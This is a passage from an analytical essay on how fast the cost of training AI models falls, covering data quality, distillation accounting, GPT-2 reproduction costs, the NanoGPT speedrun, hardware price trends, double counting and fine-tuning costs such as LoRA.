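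Hans Gundlach, first author on the MIT study, came to a different view after looking at attempts to reproduce GPT-2. He writes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) that "it is not the data, but how you use it". The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. By Karpathy's account, the original model was trained on about 100 billion tokens. For the smallest GPT-2, the number of training tokens fell about tenfold.

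However, OpenAI's 100 billion training tokens were probably about ten passes through a corpus of some 10 billion, and a model learns less from later passes. OpenAI also didn't yet know the best ratio of training text to model weights. With a larger corpus repeated fewer times and a better ratio, it might have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently on text of the same quality. Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone, with the amount of data fixed, made training 2 to 4 times more efficient, while better data and better use of it together improved efficiency by a factor of around 10 or more at some scales.

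Patel and Han's result is evidence that quality matters more than this. They chose the best ratio of text to weights for every combination, and even OpenWebText was large enough for their budgets without much repetition, so better use of data can explain little of their factor of 12.0. But Gundlach's caveat applies to both results. FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more than GPT-2's corpus did, and a corpus selected to improve test scores has a similar advantage on OLMES. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

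Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, avoided this problem by deliberately adding different levels of noise to training data. They also added a measure of data quality to the scaling law. With cleaner data, a much smaller model could reach the same loss, although moderate corruption did limited harm. This confirms that data quality can substitute for compute. But random noise is a poor model of the difference between a forum post and a textbook, so we can't tell from this result how much real corpora have improved.

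Loss on a fixed collection of unseen text would be a useful second measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company has long tracked its models this way, and that loss on its current collection fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. The recent models also used more compute, so these figures don't isolate the effect of data. If someone repeated Patel and Han's experiment with this measure, a training corpus would benefit less from resembling exam questions, so I expect the gain from data would be smaller than 12x.

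### Who counts the teacher's compute?

Some of the best training data comes from other models. In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a teacher can supply a probability for every possible token, so the student learns more from each example. Developers also create synthetic data by using strong models to write new examples or rephrase old text. Epoch AI notes that estimates of training compute usually leave out the larger model, so both methods can make the student look very efficient.

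Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full account. With the usual six FLOP per weight and token for training, and two for running a model, their formula becomes

total FLOP = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the numbers of weights in the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens in the student's training and D_T the number in the teacher's. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is training the teacher.

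Training a student with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If its teacher has 10 billion weights and was trained on 200 billion tokens, running the teacher takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training it took 1.2 × 10²². The total is about 24 times the compute for the student's training alone. If 100 students share the teacher, its training adds only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per student.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights to find out when distillation is worthwhile. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, a single student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even when they left out the teacher's compute, ordinary training matched distillation once the compute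 budget was large enough.

DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is a common example of the savings, but the best-known figure for its training compute appears to be wrong. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) does report the 97 per cent, for a model with 40 per cent fewer weights. It says DistilBERT was trained on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. It compares this with RoBERTa, a later model than BERT, which was trained on 1,024 V100s for one day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT's chip-hours are 2.9 per cent of RoBERTa's, so the 3 per cent figure seems to compare DistilBERT with RoBERTa instead of BERT. DistilBERT also started with weights copied from every other layer of BERT, so it directly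 reused some of BERT's training.

In the more recent *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined the predictions of several models, then distilled the group into one student model an eighth of the group's total size. The student kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining the models. Counting only the student's compute would leave out the compute used to train the group.

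The gain from synthetic data depends on the size of the model that writes it. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a 2026 blog post, cites the BeyondWeb project, which made training 7.7 times faster by rephrasing web documents. The following estimates assume that a model writes all the training text and that training uses each token once, and they leave out the compute for reading the original documents. If the model writing the text is the same size as the one being trained, it adds a third to the compute for each token, and the gain falls from 7.7x to 5.8x. If it has ten times as many weights, the gain falls to 1.8x, and at about 20 times as many the gain disappears. Reusing the text would restore some of the gain.

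Whether to count the cost of training the teacher model depends on the question. The high catch-up rates may be right for someone who wants to reproduce last year's capability and can use an existing teacher without paying for its training. They would be misleading for the industry as a whole, which must keep paying for new teachers. But uncounted teacher costs are unlikely to explain all the fast estimates, because some of those estimates exclude distilled models.

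### Who can get the data?

All the corpora in Patel and Han's experiment are public, so a small developer can get the measured gain from data with little more effort than downloading one. With hardware improving 1.4x a year, their joint rate for recipes and data implies that costs fall by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The factor is about 1.7 for a developer who can use the new recipes but has to keep the old data because the subject is narrow or the text is confidential.

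Other data is harder to get. The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on HellaSwag with about ten times less compute. Steven Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, presumably from Google's scans, but conceded that better tuning could also explain the difference. If the books were responsible, an outsider with the same chips and model design but without those books would have had to pay about ten times as much for compute to match Gopher's score.

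Expert-written material is expensive as well as private. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, mostly from large AI developers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated websites and software in which models practise tasks. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and set marking criteria. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such data should make training more efficient for the companies that own it, though he can't say by how much.

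An outsider can get some of this data indirectly by training on the answers of a model that learned from it. Patel thinks open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because competitors can copy data through a public service, but can't copy training tricks that way. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because developers also publish recipes, which help competitors too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) estimates that smaller companies can multiply their effective compute severalfold by training on other models' answers, and reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did so illicitly.

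The price of tokens from a teacher model matters more to a small developer than to a large one. In *What I learned this week*, Patel guesses that a competitor might need a trillion tokens from a leading model, which would cost $25 million at $25 per million tokens. He calls that nothing, which may be true for a company that spends billions. At that price, someone with $5,000 could buy 200 million tokens, which may be enough to teach a narrow skill but is far too few to pre-train a general model. A developer who uses an open-weight teacher doesn't pay per token but still has to pay for the computing to run it.

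Preparing data also takes compute. A developer who followed the advice in the post *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* would spend five times as much in total as on the training run alone. If the better data made that run eight times cheaper, the whole project would be only 1.6 times cheaper the first time. The saving grows each time the developer reuses the data, and the post argues that a good dataset stays useful for years while a model soon becomes obsolete.

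Curation can't keep producing gains like this indefinitely. Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, so part of the progress they measured came from choosing better text from a finite supply. A small training run needs only a few billion good tokens, so it can use a very selective filter. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens or more, and a filter that keeps a tenth of the available text may leave so little that they have to repeat it many times.

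Better training methods can reduce the amount of data a model needs. By combining repetition, stronger safeguards against memorisation and groups of larger models, Kim and colleagues matched the best result of their baseline method with 5.17 times less data. Their experiments were small, with 200 million tokens, and set no limit on compute. The method uses more computing to make up for scarce text, so it may raise the cost of training. The other option is to add synthetic data. According to Transformer, this works well in mathematics and programming, where a developer can generate many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check. In subjects without such a check, further gains are more likely to depend on paying people to write new material.

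## How much cheaper is it to train the same model again, and how much of that is hardware?

The estimates so far measure FLOP or the price of running a model. We can also compare training costs in dollars for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, because programmers have since trained models that match it and published the cost. That cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5x a year for hardware and methods together, well below the forecast's 4.2x.

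### From $43,000 to under $50

OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion weights, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At $8 an hour per device, that comes to about $43,000. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 in 24 hours on eight H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives the hourly price as $28 for all eight, compared with $256 for the 32 TPUs in 2019. The later results come from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small open-source program for training language models, with a leaderboard for the fastest run to beat GPT-2.

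| Date | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 | $24 | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 | $24 | $40 |

The last time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, and its cost assumes the same hourly price.

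Karpathy calculated from the January result that the cost had fallen 600-fold, or about 2.5x a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). The mid-March record raises the rate to about 2.7x. If the cost had fallen 4.2x a year from the start, matching GPT-2 would have cost less than $2 by January 2026.

The cost fell about 2.2x a year between 2019 and July 2024, then 4.2x a year over the next eighteen months, the same rate as the forecast. Almost all of the recent saving came from shorter runs on the same type of chip. Part of that saving came from speeding up code that was slow to begin with. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post about the $672 run, reports that he said the code was not yet perfectly tuned. Few developers would put as much effort into making an old model cheaper to train as the contributors to a public leaderboard do.

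These runs also don't reproduce GPT-2 itself. The nanochat models have a different design and training data, and only have to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The 2024 run matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag instead, so it isn't strictly comparable to them. Each cost covers one successful run and leaves out the experiments that made it possible.

### How much of the saving is hardware?

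Steven Byrnes and Hans Gundlach have each tried to divide the saving among its causes. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* covers the whole period to 2026, while Gundlach's analysis stops at Karpathy's 2024 run.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 10x |
| Better learning methods | 5x | not separated |
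| Better data | 8x | 3x, including fewer repeats |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5x | 2.25x |
| Product | 600x | 68x |

Byrnes assumes that hardware improves by 30 per cent a year, compounded over seven years. His other three factors are guesses that bring the product to 600, and he offers them only as a plausible story. Gundlach calculates the hardware and FLOP factors separately and attributes the rest to better use of the chips.

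Gundlach's hardware gain is larger than Byrnes's, despite covering a shorter period, because it uses a peak speed for the H100 that doesn't apply to ordinary 16-bit training. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 device, which peaks at 420 trillion operations a second and costs $8 an hour, with an H100, which peaks at 1,979 trillion and costs $3.44. The H100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers in a special mode that skips some of the weights. Its peak for ordinary 16-bit training is about 990 trillion, so at the $3.50 an hour that Karpathy paid, the gain in operations per dollar by 2024 was about 5.4x. By early 2026 an H100 cost about $3 an hour, which raises the gain to 6.3x, very close to Byrnes's figure.

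Hardware therefore accounts for about 1.3x a year, or 29 per cent of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. Methods, data and better use of the chips account for the other 94x, or about 1.9x a year. In the 4.2x forecast, hardware contributes 1.4x a year and algorithms 3x, so most of the forecast's higher rate comes from algorithms.

The 94x is much harder to break down, because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training data. One paper gives 20 or 100 passes, and another gives 12, citing communication with GPT-2's developers. Gundlach uses 10, the figure Karpathy quotes. The training data contained about 10.7 billion tokens, so each pass took about 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Karpathy's 2024 run used up to 30 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. The table shows what each number of passes implies, with the hardware gain set at 5.4x.

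| Passes | FLOP in 2019 | Share of the chips' peak used in 2019 | Saving in FLOP by 2024 | Gain from better use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 12% | 3.6x | 3.3x |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14% | 4.3x | 2.8x |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 7.1x | 1.7x |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 118% | | |

If the chip count is right, OpenAI can't have made 100 passes, because that would have taken more operations than the chips could do in a week. Gundlach also rejects 20 passes, since it would mean that the 2024 run used its chips less well than OpenAI had. That objection holds with a hardware factor of 10x but not with 5.4x, so anything from 10 to 20 passes is possible. The saving in FLOP would be about the same size as the gain from better use of the chips at 10 passes, and about four times as large at 20.

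A forecast of the cost of matching an old model can use the 1.9x without dividing it further. That figure may overstate progress, because OpenAI's wasteful use of data made GPT-2 easy to improve on. But it may also understate progress, because GPT-2 is too small to benefit much from methods that work best in large runs, and CORE doesn't measure the abilities that post-training adds.

### Racing to a fixed error

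The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest founded by Jordan, removes two of these complications by fixing the data and the hardware. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes the task as training a model on eight H100s, as fast as possible, to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The target matches the loss of Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

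Contestants can change the model's design, the optimiser and the length of the passages, but they can't change the stream of training tokens. Results vary between identical runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1 per cent chance of getting such results by luck.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
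| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, word positions encoded by rotation |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimiser |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | A newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster software for long passages |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Several smaller changes |
| October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | |
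| May 2026 | 1.35 minutes | A learned gate in each attention layer, which allowed fewer training steps |

The table skips many records, so the change listed beside each time accounts only for the improvement over the record immediately before it, which may not be in the table. The October 2025 time comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The last time comes from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a post by one of the Yale students who set that record.

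The training time fell 33-fold in two years, an average of almost 6x a year, but most of the gain came early. The time fell 15-fold in under eight months, then 2.2-fold over the next sixteen, or about 1.8x a year. Early contestants mostly applied existing research. METR classified the first 77 records, set by March 2026, by the source of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Together, these factors account for the 31-fold gain to that date.

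If only the invented ideas count as new progress, the rate over those 22 months was about 1.3x a year. Including the adapted ideas raises it to about 2.4x. The contest gives only a rough range for recent progress, because the lower figure leaves out techniques that were new when contestants borrowed them and the higher one includes some older ideas.

Gundlach deals with the catching up differently, by assuming that Karpathy's baseline represents the methods of 2019 and spreading the total saving in FLOP, about 30x, over the seven years to 2026. This gives 1.6x a year at fixed data. Including a further 10x for better data and better use of data would raise the rate to about 2.2x. The 1.9x from the cost of GPT-2 lies between these figures, but it isn't independent of them, because Karpathy took many of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun.

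Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations. By February 2025, contestants had cut training tokens 14-fold, from the baseline's 10 billion to 0.73 billion, and training time 15-fold. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1x over the whole contest. The baseline already used efficient software, which left little room to run operations faster.

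### Do the tricks work anywhere else?

A method that wins the contest may only suit a model of this size trained on this collection of text. Jordan agrees that some methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model, such as a cap on how extreme its raw predictions can be. Gundlach adds that some settings may work only at one scale. Gundlach's rate would imply a 6.8x gain between 2019 and 2023, while the MIT experiments imply 2.85x. Gundlach suspects that tricks specific to the contest explain some of the gap, and that the MIT group missed some real innovations.

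Jordan tested the methods on a larger model in October 2024, when the contest record was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. They trained a model of 1.5 billion weights to GPT-2's level on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's run would have cost $576 at the same hourly price, about 2.5 times as much. So about two-thirds or more of the speedup remained at twelve times the model size. Chinese developers have also used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. These results are good evidence that some of the early methods work on larger models, but they don't cover the later records, which rely more on small adjustments.

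The rules also exclude some real improvements. In January 2025, when the official record was almost 3 minutes, one contestant finished in 2.77 by dividing the text into tokens differently. This reduced the work needed for each prediction, but the rules don't allow it. They don't allow better data either, although a new dataset cut nanochat's time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

The contest also gives some idea of what progress costs. METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers imply that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400. Halving the training time would therefore take about $170,000 of labour and save less than a dollar per run. Anyone who copies the published code avoids this cost, but a company that has to discover its own methods recovers it only if it spends a great deal on training.

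### How fast does hardware improve?

The forecast's other factor, hardware price-performance, looks more reliable, but it also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and calculated each one's 32-bit FLOP per second per dollar of purchase price.

| Processors | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 years | 1.33x |
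| Those common in machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.40x |
| Best value in each month | 2.95 years | 1.26x |
| Those with 16-bit data, measured at 16 bits | 2.30 years | 1.35x |

The first two rows correspond to the usual figures of 1.3x and 1.4x a year. Epoch AI prefers 1.3x, a doubling time of about 2.5 years, because part of the faster trend for machine learning processors may come from developers choosing better processors over time. That faster trend is based on only 26 processors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.25x to 1.57x. The data also end before the H100 went on sale, so using either figure for 2026 assumes that the trend has continued.

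Number precision makes a larger difference than the choice between 1.3x and 1.4x. Epoch AI found similar trends for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, but a developer who switches from 32-bit to 16-bit also gets a large one-time speedup. A data series that stays at 32 bits leaves out this speedup, while one that always uses the fastest advertised mode includes it, even if most training methods can't yet use that mode.

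A chip's peak speed also matters less than its utilisation, the share of that speed that a training run achieves. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists utilisation of 30 per cent for a single chip in 2019, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39 per cent for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure it lists is 55 per cent, for a system called MegaScale. Large developers have therefore gained less than 2x from better utilisation in six years, and most of their work on it went into keeping it from falling as they connected more chips. A small developer with badly written software could still make a much larger one-time gain.

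### Buying and renting

Most people who train a small model rent chips, so the purchase price affects them only indirectly. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 45 large training runs from the purchase price of the hardware, spread over its useful life, plus energy. Using cloud rental prices instead made the costs about twice as high on average. A forecast that switches from one kind of price to the other would therefore show costs roughly halving or doubling even if the technology stayed the same.

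Karpathy notes that the two-hour nanochat run, which costs $48 at the ordinary rental price, can cost as little as $15 on spare capacity that the provider may reclaim at any time. Comparing that $15 with the $43,000 from 2019 would raise the yearly fall to 3.1x, but it wouldn't be a like-for-like comparison, because the $43,000 is based on the ordinary price.

Hardware is also only part of what a large developer spends. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the development costs of four large models, staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy the rest. If hardware becomes 1.4x cheaper, a fall of 29 per cent, and nothing else changes, the total cost falls by 13 to 19 per cent.

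### Did a FLOP get cheaper in 2026?

Recent H100 rental prices show little decline. Karpathy paid $3.50 an hour for each chip in July 2024. Jordan's figure of $576 for the same 24-hour run, published no later than February 2025, implies $3. Karpathy still gave about $3 as the current price in March 2026. These prices are rounded and may come from different providers. They imply that renting an H100 got about 10 per cent cheaper a year if measured from July 2024, or no cheaper if measured from February 2025.

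The hardware trend depends on people moving to newer chips. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, at 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip, about four times the rate per H100 in Llama 3.1's training. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a GB300 makes each operation cheaper only if it rents for less than about $12 an hour. The comparison is inexact because the models differ and the newer system may use lower-precision numbers. NVIDIA credits chips, networking and software together, so we can't tell from its figure how much of the gain comes from hardware.

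Higher memory prices could also cancel some of the gain from faster chips, because AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. The available rental prices do not establish that a FLOP got cheaper in 2026. This makes the forecast's supposed floor of 1.4x a year less reliable, since someone who keeps renting the same chips at the same price gets a hardware factor of 1.

### Counting one improvement twice

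A forecaster who multiplies the hardware factor by the algorithmic factor must count each improvement in only one of them. Byrnes gives two examples of improvements that could be counted in both.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster of chips that runs at 60 per cent of its peak speed. The developer buys more chips, and utilisation falls to 40 per cent because the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other. Engineers then rewrite the software and restore utilisation to 60 per cent, which makes training 1.5 times faster. But each chip now does only as much useful work as it did in the smaller cluster, so a dollar buys as many FLOP as it did before the expansion. If a forecaster counts the 1.5x as algorithmic progress and also counts all the extra chips at the original 60 per cent utilisation, the estimate of the developer's effective compute will be 1.5 times too high.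 If the forecaster uses the 1.5x to predict the cost of a fixed capability, the predicted cost will fall by a third while the real cost stays the same.

As a second example, suppose a new chip is faster with low-precision numbers. Training a model costs $130 on the old chip and $100 on the new one, but only after engineers adapt the training method so that the lower precision doesn't harm the model. The 1.3x saving requires both the chip and the new method. Someone who tracks hardware could record it as 1.3x more FLOP per dollar, while the engineers record it as a 1.3x gain from their method. Multiplying the two counts the same saving twice, which gives 1.69x and a predicted cost of $77 instead of the actual $100.

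The real gain can also be much smaller than the increase in a chip's peak speed. An H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. But when Karpathy used 8-bit numbers in nanochat and changed the model's size at the same time, training time fell only about 4 per cent, from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. A hardware series based on the 8-bit peak would have shown a 2x gain.

Estimates of GPT-2's efficiency gain show how large the problem can be. According to METR, Parker Whitfill estimates that training the small GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between 2019 and the recent speedrun records, while Gundlach estimates a total cost reduction of about 75x. Both researchers estimate that FLOP efficiency improved by 1.6x to 1.7x a year, so they must disagree mostly about how much faster the same operations now run. Whitfill's figure includes the move to 16-bit numbers. Multiplying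 it by the 6.3x hardware gain, which already assumes 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, would give a cost reduction of about 4,500x, but the cost of matching the large GPT-2 fell by only about 600x. The models differ in size, but counting the faster arithmetic twice probably explains part of the gap.

A forecaster can also leave an improvement out of both factors. The 2024 language-model study's rate of 3x a year counts only the reduction in FLOP, so it excludes gains from doing the same number of operations faster. Epoch AI's hardware trend uses 32-bit speeds, so it excludes the switch to lower precision. Multiplying the two rates would therefore miss the saving from low-precision training. The safest approach is to measure hardware by the useful operations a dollar buys in real training runs, and algorithms by the number of those operations needed.

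### What did Amodei mean by 4x?

In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that progress was making a given level of capability about 4x cheaper each year. He wrote that AI companies regularly find improvements they call compute multipliers, most of them around 1.2x, some around 2x and a few around 10x. With a 2x multiplier, a developer could reach the same score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million.

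It is unclear whether Amodei's guess of 4x a year includes hardware. Amodei lists better designs and more efficient ways of running a model on its chips as multipliers, and adds that new hardware has the same effect. Amodei then cites a 2020 rate of 1.68x a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, and says that it leaves out efficiency and hardware. The guess of 4x comes directly after this, so it may include both. If it does, the comparable figure is the forecast's 4.2x, and dividing the 4x by the 1.4x for hardware leaves about 2.9x for algorithms. If the 4x covers algorithms alone, multiplying it by 1.4 gives a total of 5.6x a year.

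Byrnes thinks the figure comes largely from double counting. He takes it to imply a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years, but he credits improvements to the core learning method with less than 10x since 2018. Better data and longer passages could explain some of the rest, but he doubts they explain enough. Faster software can't keep adding large gains either, because utilisation can't go above 100 per cent and a number can't have less than one bit. He suspects that Amodei counts restored utilisation and low-precision training as algorithmic progress, as in the two examples above. Byrnes points out that Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

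The 3,000x figure comes from only one possible reading of Amodei's words. He was guessing the rate in 2025 and said that progress had probably sped up a lot since 2020. If the rate was 1.68x a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4x a year by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330x. Byrnes considers this reading too generous, but it fits what Amodei wrote. It also fits better with the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell slowly at first and then by 4.2x a year after mid-2024.

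Amodei may also be counting improvements that Byrnes leaves out. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that post-training should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model with good post-training can match a much larger one without it. Anthropic can measure that gain directly, along with the effect of methods and data it doesn't publish. That is good reason to take 4x seriously as an estimate of what a leading company gains each year, but there is less reason to apply it to an outsider, who may not have those methods or that data. Amodei didn't say exactly what the figure includes, so a forecaster can't safely multiply it by a separate hardware rate.

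## Do fine-tuning costs fall at the same rate?

The rates given so far describe the cost of training a model from scratch or of running one. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has to keep its design and number of weights, so most of the progress behind the 3x-a-year rate can't make fine-tuning cheaper. Better pre-training data helps only if someone uses it to train a new base model. For a given model and dataset, full fine-tuning gets cheaper only through cheaper computing or better use of the chips.

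### What one job costs

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it takes as many operations per weight and token as pre-training:

FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a company wants a model with 70 billion weights to write technical documents in its house style, and has 5,000 examples of about 20,000 tokens each. That is 100 million tokens, so one pass through the data takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The dataset's size is realistic, since the largest of the four business-customer datasets used in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) has almost exactly the same number and length of examples.

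NVIDIA's *25.04 performance summary* lists 1,619 tokens a second per H100 for full fine-tuning of Llama 3 70B on 32 chips. At that speed the job takes 17.2 chip-hours, or about half an hour on all 32. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price of an H100 in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour, so the job costs about $67. At the speed in NVIDIA's *24.12 performance summary*, which covers an earlier version of the same software, the job takes 16.6 chip-hours, so the newer version was no faster.

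Few customers would pay as little as $67. NVIDIA tuned its software for this test, whereas O'Neill and colleagues reached only single-digit to low-teens percentages of their chips' peak 16-bit speed, partly because they split even small models across eight chips. At 10 per cent of an H100's peak, the example would take 118 chip-hours and cost about $460. Together AI, which fine-tunes open models for customers, lists prices starting at $2.03 per million tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, or $203 for the job. The customer would probably also need several trial runs, and preparing 5,000 good examples could easily cost more than the computing.

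The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the passage. NVIDIA measured its speed on passages of 4,096 tokens, so 20,000-token examples would run more slowly. This extra work can raise the price. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists a charge of $1.50 per million tokens to train its Inkling 2 Small model on passages of up to 64,000 tokens, and $3.00 for the version that takes 256,000.

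### The same job on newer chips

A B200, the successor to the H100, does this job about twice as fast. NVIDIA's *performance summary* gives 3,357 tokens a second per chip, which reduces the job to 8.3 chip-hours. But Sarı's median price for a B200 is $7.99 an hour, about twice the price of an H100, so the job costs $66 instead of $67.

The new chips look slightly better on another test, a fixed fine-tuning job on Llama 2 70B from the industry benchmark MLPerf. NVIDIA reported that eight H100s finished the job in just over 28 minutes, and later reported a 2.5-fold speedup on Blackwell, the B200's generation. At the November prices, that speedup would make the job about 18 per cent cheaper.

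Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January 2026, so repeating the same job on the same chips cost about a third more. Prices for fine-tuning services also rose. Huynh (2026), *Tinker Model Pricing*, shows Thinking Machines Lab's charge for training Qwen3-8B rising from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July. The recent rate of decline for a fixed model and dataset was therefore roughly zero or negative, well below both the 4.2x forecast and its floor of 1.4x.

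### Training a small correction

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The weights in each layer form a grid of numbers, or matrix, W. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million weights. With B only 16 columns wide and A only 16 rows high (a "rank" of 16), the two together contain about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many.

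The saving in FLOP is much smaller. Full fine-tuning takes six operations per weight and token: two compute the layer's output, two pass the error back to the previous layer, and two work out how to change the weight. LoRA skips only the last two, because the text and the error still have to pass through every frozen weight. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) counts the multiply-and-add steps per token for a matrix with N rows and columns and a correction of rank R. Full fine-tuning takes 3N² steps, and LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR. In the example above, LoRA takes 67 per cent as many steps as full fine-tuning.

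LoRA therefore reduces the 70-billion-weight job from 4.2 × 10¹⁹ to about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. NVIDIA's H100s ran the LoRA job at 2,621 tokens a second per chip, which cuts the cost from $67 to $42. The cost fell slightly more than the FLOP did, probably because the LoRA run used eight chips instead of 32 and spent less time moving data between them. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that, at matched settings, each training step took nearly as long with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so the chips did less useful work per second.

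LoRA saves the most on memory. Full fine-tuning stores a correction for every weight, along with the optimiser's running averages, often at high precision. A common arrangement takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for 70 billion weights, which is the memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s. LoRA freezes nearly all the weights, and these need only 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total.

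Quantised fine-tuning saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one H100. The usual method converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation, so it doesn't reduce the number of operations. It can still lower the cost by making it possible to use fewer or cheaper chips. Sarı's median price for an RTX 4090, a gaming card with much less memory than an H100, is $0.48 an hour.

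### A survey from 2023

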